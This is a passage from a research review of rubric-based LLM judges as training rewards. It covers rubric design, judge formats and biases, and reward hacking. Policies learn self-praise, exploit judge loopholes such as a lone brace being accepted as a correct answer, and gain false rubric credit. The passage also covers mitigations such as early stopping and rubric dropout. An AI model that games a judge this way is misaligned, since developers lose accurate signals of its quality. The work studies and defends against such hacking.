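The rambling answer scores (2 − 4)/10 = −0.2, and the clear one scores 10/10 = 1.

Gunjal and colleagues use no negative weights in training. They reword each pitfall as something to achieve, such as "does not suggest that a single tablet is harmless", and give it a positive weight. The positive weights then total 14, and the rambling answer scores 2/14, or 0.14, instead of −0.2. Rewording the criterion shrinks every gap between answers by the same factor, so the advantages are the same if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

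The weights can matter more. An answer that meets the first three criteria but also calls a single tablet harmless scores 6/10. A safe answer that never explains the danger but meets the other two positive criteria scores 5/10. Training on this rubric would favour the dangerous answer, and the developer would have to set the penalty above 5 for the safe answer to score higher.

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better answer in each of 350 pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark. GPT-4o was right 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric and 42.9 percent with rubrics that a model had written from the prompt alone. When the model writing the rubrics also saw sample answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 66.8 percent.

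Their own method starts from eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to tell them apart. The method also discards near-duplicates and criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. Rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20, and accuracy reached 70.0 percent when all criteria were weighted equally.

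Weights that allow for correlated criteria raised it further, to 73.3 percent, though most of the improvement came from the choice of criteria. Without such weights, if a rubric contains both "explains the bleeding risk" and "says why the two drugs are dangerous together", an answer gets credit twice for one sentence.

### Training on rubrics

Most later experiments build on *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025). The researchers assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and as many scientific ones. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. These models labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers weighted the labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

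They used the rubrics in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion and the formula adds up the weights. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall, with relative gains over the plain rating of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria for every prompt, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

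A further experiment helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward | Reference answer used | Score (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall rating | no | 23.9 |
| Overall rating | yes | 31.7 |
| Rating with a model-written rubric | no | 32.0 |
| Rating with a model-written rubric | yes | 35.9 |
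| Rating with a human-written rubric | – | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric written without one. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" rating with a reference answer, but the gap is 0.3 points. The stronger evidence for rubrics is that combining one with a reference answer scored about four points higher than using either alone.

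The weights made little difference. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. A rubric's coverage seems to matter more than its weights, as in Shen and colleagues' results.

Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Across judges of different sizes, policies trained on rubrics scored between 0.250 and 0.279, and those trained on plain ratings scored between 0.220 and 0.254. Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge. A weakness of the main results is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench tests, so a policy that had learned that model's grading biases would look better than it was.

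### True or false, or a mark out of ten

A developer with a rubric must still decide how to query the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested three of these decisions. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, in medicine and in science, using either a weaker judge (Qwen2.5-3B) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-20B). They evaluated each trained policy on two tests, giving 16 matched comparisons for every decision. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was not used for training rewards, graded the tests.

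In the standard set-up, the judge considers one criterion at a time, writes a short critique and then answers true or false. The researchers first replaced true or false with a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings gave the higher average score in ten of the 16 comparisons, including seven of eight with the stronger judge but only three of eight with the weaker one. The largest gain with the stronger judge was from 0.557 to 0.589, on a test of research questions. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A fair coin lands heads at least ten times in 16 tosses about 23 percent of the time, so the overall count is weak evidence that ratings are better, though the pattern with the stronger judge is more convincing.

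Zhang and colleagues checked the judges against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. Using ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts improved the weaker judge's accuracy in three of four settings but reduced the stronger judge's accuracy in all four. The stronger judge was nevertheless the one whose ratings trained better policies. Ratings appeared more stable when the researchers repeated a call, but part of this difference comes from the measure, which counts a one-point change in rating as 90 percent agreement and a change from true to false as zero agreement.

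This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties. Suppose two answers both explain why warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together, one in a careful paragraph and the other in half a sentence. A true-or-false judge gives both the full weight of 5. A judge that rates them 10 and 6 gives them 5 and 3, so GRPO can favor the first. In the standard set-up, between 26 and 38 percent of the pairs in a group had identical rewards. Ratings reduced this share in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. In seven of the eight, they also reduced the share of groups in which every answer had the same reward.

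Ties matter even when only some of the rewards in a group are equal. Zhang and colleagues give an example with eight rewards: six of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied. The six top answers all get an advantage of 0.47, so the update cannot favour the best of them. The answer that scored 0 gets the largest advantage in magnitude, −2.56.

### Why a constant score adds nothing

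A judge that gives every answer in a group the same score has no effect on their order. The proof is short. Let answer *i* have a reward *b*<sub>i</sub> from other sources, and let the judge add the same amount *c* to each:

$$r_i = b_i + c, \qquad \text{mean}(r) = \text{mean}(b) + c$$

$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = b_i - \text{mean}(b)$$

If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, that constant cancels when the group's mean is subtracted from each reward. The standard deviation doesn't change either, so every answer keeps the advantage it would have had without the judge. If the judge is the only source of reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. Some rewards multiply by the judge's score instead of adding it. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a quality score by a measure of how much a piece of reasoning helped another model succeed,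 then adds the product to a reward for solving the task. A constant quality score would change the size of that product but would not by itself favor any answer.

Scores that are almost constant have little effect when added to a reward with much larger differences, but they can have a large effect when used alone. This is because dividing by the spread gives ratings of 9, 9, 9 and 8 the same advantages as ratings of 9, 9, 9 and 1. If a judge rates nearly every answer 9, a group of answers therefore provides no training signal when all its ratings are equal, and a single answer rated one point below the rest receives a large penalty.

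Fewer ties alone do not make a reward better, though. In Zhang and colleagues' next experiment, some rewards with more ties led to better policies.

### Critiques and batches

The researchers compared three judge formats: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict alone. Verdict then critique gave the best score in 12 of 16 cases, including two ties. These were all eight cases with the weaker judge and four with the stronger one. In medicine, the weaker judge produced more tied rewards with this format (for the smaller policy, 43.7 percent of pairs against 36.3 percent), but the smaller policy still scored higher on both medical tests.

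Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to a mistaken verdict. This would explain why putting the verdict first helps, but not why verdict-then-critique also beat the verdict alone, since a critique written after the verdict cannot influence it. The request for an explanation may change how the judge decides, or the difference may be partly chance. The wording of the request can have large effects. With the stronger judge and Qwen3-1.7B in medicine, asking for the verdict alone raised the share of tied pairs to 69.4 percent, from about 35 percent with a critique before or after the verdict.

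With 7.5 criteria per prompt and eight answers, marking criteria one at a time takes 60 calls to the judge, more than twice as many as comparing every pair of answers. Batching takes eight, because the judge marks an answer against the whole rubric in one call. However, the batched version won only six of the 16 comparisons, and its verdicts were less accurate in seven of eight settings. The weaker judge became more lenient, especially on criteria in the first part of the list. In science, its share of groups with no differences in score rose from 4.7 to 25.3 percent for one policy and from 2.6 to 33.8 percent for the other. The stronger judge's marking changed much less, so batching may be a reasonable way to reduce calls with a capable judge.

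When the researchers repeated the experiments with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings gave better results in three of four tests. Putting the verdict before the critique also worked better than the reverse order in three of four, while batching improved results in two tests and worsened them in the other two.

### The same rubric with different judges

Most of these studies use a single judge. In *Judging the Judges*, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, compared five judges while keeping the rubrics fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 100 steps on Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts, using one of the judges in each run. The judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. The table shows scores on the 3,931 English conversations in HealthBench. The length figures come from a sample of 1,000 of these conversations and do not cover the Qwen judge.

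| Training judge | Score | Average length (characters) | Answers reaching 4,000 characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 3,869 | 42.9% |

All five judges improved the policy, but the best improved it about twice as much as the worst. A more expensive judge did not guarantee a better policy. A policy trained with GPT-4o, which is larger and more expensive than GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.335.

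GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, so the team had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade the same answers. The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini fell from 33.9 to 30.8 percent, while that of the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 fell only from 33.8 to 33.2. The tie for first place had come at least partly from using GPT-4o-mini for both training and grading. Scores under the new grader still varied with the training judge, by almost five points between the policies trained with DeepSeek and Gemini.

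In science the effect is less certain. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond ranged from 34.5 to 40.6 percent depending on the judge, and DeepSeek, one of the two best judges in medicine, was the worst. But when the team averaged over ten orders of the answer choices, the range narrowed to 36.1–38.4 percent, which includes the untrained model's 37.0 percent.

### Longer answers

Answers grew to roughly two to three times their original length under all four judges for which lengths were reported. The judge's preference affects length, since the policy trained with Gemini as judge wrote much shorter answers than the one trained with GPT-OSS, even though the prompts and rubrics were the same.

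Some of the extra length was useless or harmful. On the sample of 1,000 conversations, the team stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens. The GPT-OSS policy, which almost always reached that limit, scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. On the full test, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 0.322. It had apparently learned to write answers that scored well only if they weren't cut off.

A length penalty during training fixed much of this for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini. Its average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and its score on the sample rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Some of the gain may have come from fewer answers hitting the short limit and stopping halfway, but at least half of the text was still unnecessary. LoRA, a form of training that updates only a small set of added weights and needs fewer computing resources, had a similar effect on length. Its answers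 averaged 1,629 characters and scored 0.295.

### Averaging judges and dropping disputed answers

Using two judges might help if they have different strengths. The Berkeley team averaged the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek, and the resulting policy scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 of the policies trained with one judge alone. Averaging hides disagreement between the judges. Ratings of 5 and 2 average to 3.5, and so do ratings of 4 and 3, although in the first case one judge rates the answer excellent and the other rates it poor. Averaging also gives the worse judge as much weight as the better one.

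The team then removed disputed answers from the update. If an answer's two ratings differed by more than 30 percent of the scale's range, the program replaced its reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. This set the answer's advantage to zero, so it had no effect on the policy. The change removed about 5 percent of answers and raised the score to 0.347, slightly above the score with DeepSeek alone.

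Their best method also uses each judge's uncertainty. Before a judge prints a rating from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each digit. The program calculates the expected rating *E* and its variance, and gives the judge a confidence of

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}$$

A judge that puts 60 percent probability on a rating of 4 and 40 percent on 5 has an expected rating of 4.4 and a confidence of 0.81. A judge split evenly between 2 and 5 has an expected rating of 3.5 and a confidence of 0.31. Weighting the two expected ratings by confidence gives about 4.15, compared with 3.95 for a plain average. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, confidence weighting scored 0.330 with disputed answers included and 0.364 with them dropped. Two cheap judges cost $4.46 for a training run, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o alone.

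The benefit of dropping disputed answers is less certain than it looks from these numbers. When the same two judges gave ordinary whole-number ratings, the policy scored 0.295 with disputed answers dropped, which is worse than with either judge alone. The results for Gemini and DeepSeek also varied erratically with the threshold. On the sample of 1,000, the policy scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2 percent of answers dropped, and 0.330 with 5 percent dropped. It is hard to see why dropping 2 percent would lower the score by about four points and dropping 5 percent would raise it by about two, unless chance differences between training runs are about that large. When GLM-5.3-Flash graded the answers, the Gemini and DeepSeek average with dropping scored 32.2 percent, below the 33.2 percent for DeepSeek alone. Only the method with confidence weights still beat DeepSeek alone, at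 35.5 percent.

The disagreements were systematic. In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the program dropped about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6 percent of those higher than DeepSeek had. One rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the policy's answer said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini's expected rating for that answer was 4.99, and DeepSeek's was 1.96.

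The Berkeley team warn that dropping such answers can remove a case where one judge has correctly spotted a safety problem. If a strict judge gave the rambling warfarin answer a 2 for calling a single tablet harmless, and a lenient judge gave it a 5, the answer would be dropped and the policy would receive no penalty for the advice.

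## What training does with a judge's errors

Some of an LLM judge's errors are random. Others, which researchers call biases, depend on a feature that has no bearing on quality, such as length or tone. A bias that changes a few verdicts in a one-off evaluation can do much more harm as part of a reward, because training teaches the model to produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

### Biases measured on fixed answers

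*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 biases using pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For most of the biases, a language model rewrote both answers, removing the biasing feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. In a test for bias toward a confident tone, the better answer might be that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the worse one that 0.11 is "undoubtedly" greater than 0.9. Another model then checked that the better answer was still better. To test for position bias, the researchers moved the worse answer ahead of the better one. The table shows the percentage of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

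| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 45.8 |

None of these is among today's strongest models, and each has weak spots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted added length better than the others, but attractive formatting misled it as often as it misled the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Part of each figure is probably inconsistency rather than bias, since across all 12 tests, 384 of Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong but 291 changed from wrong to right.

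A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reliably indicate how biased it is. Zhou and colleagues also tested reward models, and two of them ranked about 83 percent of the unaltered pairs correctly. Adding the features made one model misrank 11.4 percent of the pairs it had ranked correctly, and the other 23.3 percent.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, is harder to measure, because a strong model that picks its own answer may be right. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore used only pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, which two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Each of 20 models saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. The baseline was how often it chose a given answer both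 times when other models had written the pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3 percent, against 42.2 percent. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Having the judge choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and taking the majority choice, reduced large biases by 31.5 percent on average.

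In GRPO, every answer in a group comes from the policy, so an equal bonus for all of them would cancel out. Self-preference still matters if some answers resemble the judge's own writing more than others do, because training would then reinforce that resemblance.

### How a small bias becomes a habit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

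$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise raises some scores and lowers others regardless of content, so it slows learning but mostly averages out over many groups. Bias doesn't average out, because whenever one answer in a group has a feature that the judge overrates and the others lack it, the update pushes the model towards that feature.

Suppose four answers to the warfarin question are equally good and each deserves 0.60. One of them ends with "This answer is complete and accurate", and the judge gives it an extra 0.05 for that. Its advantage is 1.73, and the advantage of each of the others is −0.58. A bonus of 0.01 would produce the same advantages. After the update, the policy writes the sentence more often. Once all four answers contain it, the bonus cancels out, but the policy has already learned to write the sentence, and no difference in reward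 discourages it.

Training can reinforce an error only if the policy happens to produce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this fact to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. For 14 patterns of this kind, the researchers calculated an *exposure*, the number of undeserved rewards to expect in each training step:

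$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of answers per step (256 in these runs), $\hat{p}$ is the share of the policy's answers that show the pattern before training, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern. A pattern that appears in 2 percent of answers and that the judge accepts on 60 percent of problems has an exposure of about 3.1. A pattern that the judge accepts on 90 percent of problems has an exposure of only about 1.2 if it appears in 0.5 percent of answers.

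The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern with the highest judge false-positive rate alone would have predicted the first one exploited in six of the 12 runs, and choosing by the policy's own rate alone would have done so in two. The researchers had to plant the patterns through fine-tuning, because only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers contained one. The results are therefore better evidence of which pattern a policy exploits first when several are available than of how often an ordinary policy would find one.

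A more accurate judge could be easier to exploit. Fine-tuning one judge raised its accuracy from 93.3 to 97.9 percent, but the fine-tuned version accepted the lone brace on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

No policy exploited a judge on easy problems, and the formula for advantages explains why. If one answer in a group of eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is 2.65. If six of the eight earn 1, each of those six answers has an advantage of 0.58. On a hard problem, an undeserved reward is often the only reward in the group, so the answer that received it gets the larger advantage.

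### Known biases added to a judge

On open-ended tasks, it is hard to tell whether a rising score comes from better answers or from bias. Wang and colleagues built a test environment, CHERRL, with a known bias that they added themselves. Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against its rubric, and this score stands in for true quality. The same model then checks the answer for one chosen feature, and the reward rises by 0.5 if the feature is there. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself.

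The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on two datasets, VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature had both passed a threshold. Hacking began in six of the eight runs. The last column shows the trained model's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task, IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the HealthBench runs.

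| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

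The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. On both datasets, hacking began earlier where the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, whereas the low scores of poor answers slow the reinforcement of a feature common in them. There were only six runs, but the order was the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

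The two runs without hacking were the one that rewarded blessings on VerInstruct and the one that rewarded the special format on HealthBench. The researchers think these features were too rare for the policy to come across, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account of exposure. The format was also the slowest to spread on VerInstruct. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66 percent of attempts and each of the other three features in at least 95 percent.

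Training without an added bias raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All three hacked VerInstruct models finished below their starting point. On HealthBench, only the self-praising model fell below its starting point, while the other two made a small part of the normal improvement.

Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers. The self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, slightly more than the original model's 10.3 and clearly more than the 8.5 of the model trained without the bias. The researchers suspect that the evaluator favored the same habits that the training had rewarded.

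A developer who doesn't know what the bias is can look for it in the training logs. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, but didn't tell it about the added feature. The agent compared early answers with late ones, formed a guess about what had changed, and searched for the step where the change began. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

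### Correcting one bias at a time

A developer who identifies a bias can penalise it, as the Berkeley team did for length with some success. But penalising one feature can lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a learned reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered in free text, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its stated confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have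 considered the penalty a success.

Results were consistent across four runs at each setting, and training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy. The likely explanation is that removing expressions of doubt shortens answers, and reward models tend to favour a confident tone anyway. The experiment used a reward model rather than a prompted judge, but the judges in Zhou and colleagues' tests also favoured long and confident answers.

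Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an evaluator cannot tell a successful correction from a substitution using scores on a fixed set of answers, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Training on the same corrected reward can produce different results from different starting policies, and the fixed set need not resemble what the trained policy will write. To tell the two apart, a developer has to train a policy on the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to pick the best of many samples, and then measure other features as well as the corrected one. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

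Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when they patched a judge. In four runs, they used a rule to reject one of the patterns the judge accepted. The policy exploited a different pattern each time, and in three of the four runs, exposure predicted which pattern it would be.

### False credit for rubric criteria

A judge that marks a rubric usually errs by counting a criterion as met when the answer only comes close, which is a less bizarre mistake than accepting a lone brace. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how this false credit grows during training. One model, the training judge, supplied the reward. Three stronger models, the reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), marked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

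The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts with either a weak or a strong judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge in many of the experiments described above. It agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority on 92 percent of the criteria in both subjects.

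Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

Here *w*<sub>i,k</sub> is the weight of criterion *k* for prompt *i*. *N*<sub>i,k</sub> is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met now but did not 25 steps earlier, and *J*<sub>i,k</sub> is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. If the policy has just gained credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the reference judges all reject only the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 0.3. Because *J* is 0 if even one reference judge accepts the criterion, the rate probably understates false credit.

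Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate in medicine rose from 39 to 65 percent, so by the end about two thirds of the newly earned credit was false. In science it rose from 63 to 75 percent. Under the strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained in medicine with the weak judge, showed almost the same rise as the smaller policy.

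The rate is a proportion, so it could rise simply because the policy runs out of real improvements while the number of errors stays the same. But HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, suggest that the answers did get worse. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The Berkeley team found GPT-4o-mini at least as good a training judge as GPT-OSS-120B, but their runs lasted only 100 steps, which may be too short for the damage to appear.

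Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit and had a language model describe what had gone wrong in each. The cases fall into three groups of similar size. These examples apply them to the warfarin question:

- The answer meets only part of the criterion (36.0 percent). The criterion asks for the bleeding risk and the advice to speak to a doctor or pharmacist first, and the answer mentions only the risk.
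- The judge supplies something that the answer leaves unsaid (34.6 percent). The answer says that the two drugs "don't mix well", and the judge credits it with explaining why.
- The judge accepts something related but different, or less precise (29.4 percent). The criterion asks for the signs of internal bleeding, and the answer says to look out for side effects.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made almost the same mix of errors in both subjects and throughout training. A stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

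### What a stronger judge can and cannot prevent

Maths allows a stricter test of stronger judges, because researchers can check whether an answer is correct even when the judge cannot. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on grade-school maths problems. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer.

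With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of the smaller policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent over 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33 to 25 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, accuracy stayed level. But late in training, even this judge accepted about half of all wrong solutions, up from 16 percent for one policy and 22 percent for the other. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller policy made no clear gain even then, so the judge may not explain its lack of progress.

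The undetected errors often appeared in fluent answers. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge scored the answer 0.82.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts in a setting that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers that passed rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at 20 percent. A strict panel of judges from three model families accepted 55 percent of the resulting errors. These judges had played no part in the training, so the policy had learned more than the quirks of one judge.

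### Stopping in time

A policy trained with a weak judge often improves for a while before it declines. A developer could stop training at the peak, but the training reward doesn't show when that is. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the reward was still rising at the end, long after the reference judges' scores had levelled off or begun to fall. Strong reference judges can locate the peak but are expensive to run at every checkpoint.

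The researchers propose a cheaper indicator, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in view, and how probable it finds them without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

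Each ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative because the answers are more probable with the rubric than without it. As the gap approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without seeing the rubric become more like those it would write if it could see it.

The gap followed the reference judges' scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and in each of the four main runs it peaked within 100 steps of their peak. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 percent of the reference score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping at the training reward's peak. The indicator worked, but it could prevent only a small loss in these runs.

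### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to slow the decline itself. A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every step. For instance, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well organised" on every prompt regardless of content. Their method leaves a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria out of the reward at each step. All answers in a group keep the same criteria, because otherwise a difference in reward could reflect the criteria rather than the answers. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

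On average, dropout only scales the differences between answers, and GRPO's division by the spread removes that effect. What it adds is noise, and the noise is greatest for an answer whose lead depends on a single criterion. If each criterion is left out with probability *f*, the variance of an answer's lead is

$$f(1-f) \sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2$$

where δ<sub>k</sub> is how far the answer's mark on criterion *k* lies above the group's average. Take two answers that both lead by 4 points under the full rubric, one through a single criterion with a weight of 4 and the other through four criteria with a weight of 1 each, and set every δ to 1 for simplicity. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 2 points on average. The standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the broad improvement gives the policy a steadier signal than the single trick. The researchers offer this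 as an intuition and not as a proven explanation of their results.

The study trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The table shows the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. False credit is the percentage of criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected. Both late figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

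| Test | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Late score | Late false credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench-Hard | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| HealthBench-Hard | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| ResearchQA (science) | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| ResearchQA (science) | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks with and without dropout were close, so a developer who can recognise the best checkpoint gains more by stopping there than by using dropout. The science run without dropout peaked about ten points above the level that dropout preserved. Dropout is more useful when developers can't check which checkpoint is best.

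Dropping 60 percent of the criteria lowered the late medical score by 0.5 points, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Results for smaller models were mixed, and the smallest gained nothing in medicine from dropping half. Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most. This produced a late medical score of 27.0, lower than with no intervention.

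Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25 percent of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping them together raises this to 50 percent. Grouped dropout did better than ordinary dropout at all three model sizes in both subjects, though each condition was run only once.

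### What a rubric leaves out

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to answers from the same model before training. The reference judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they were not.

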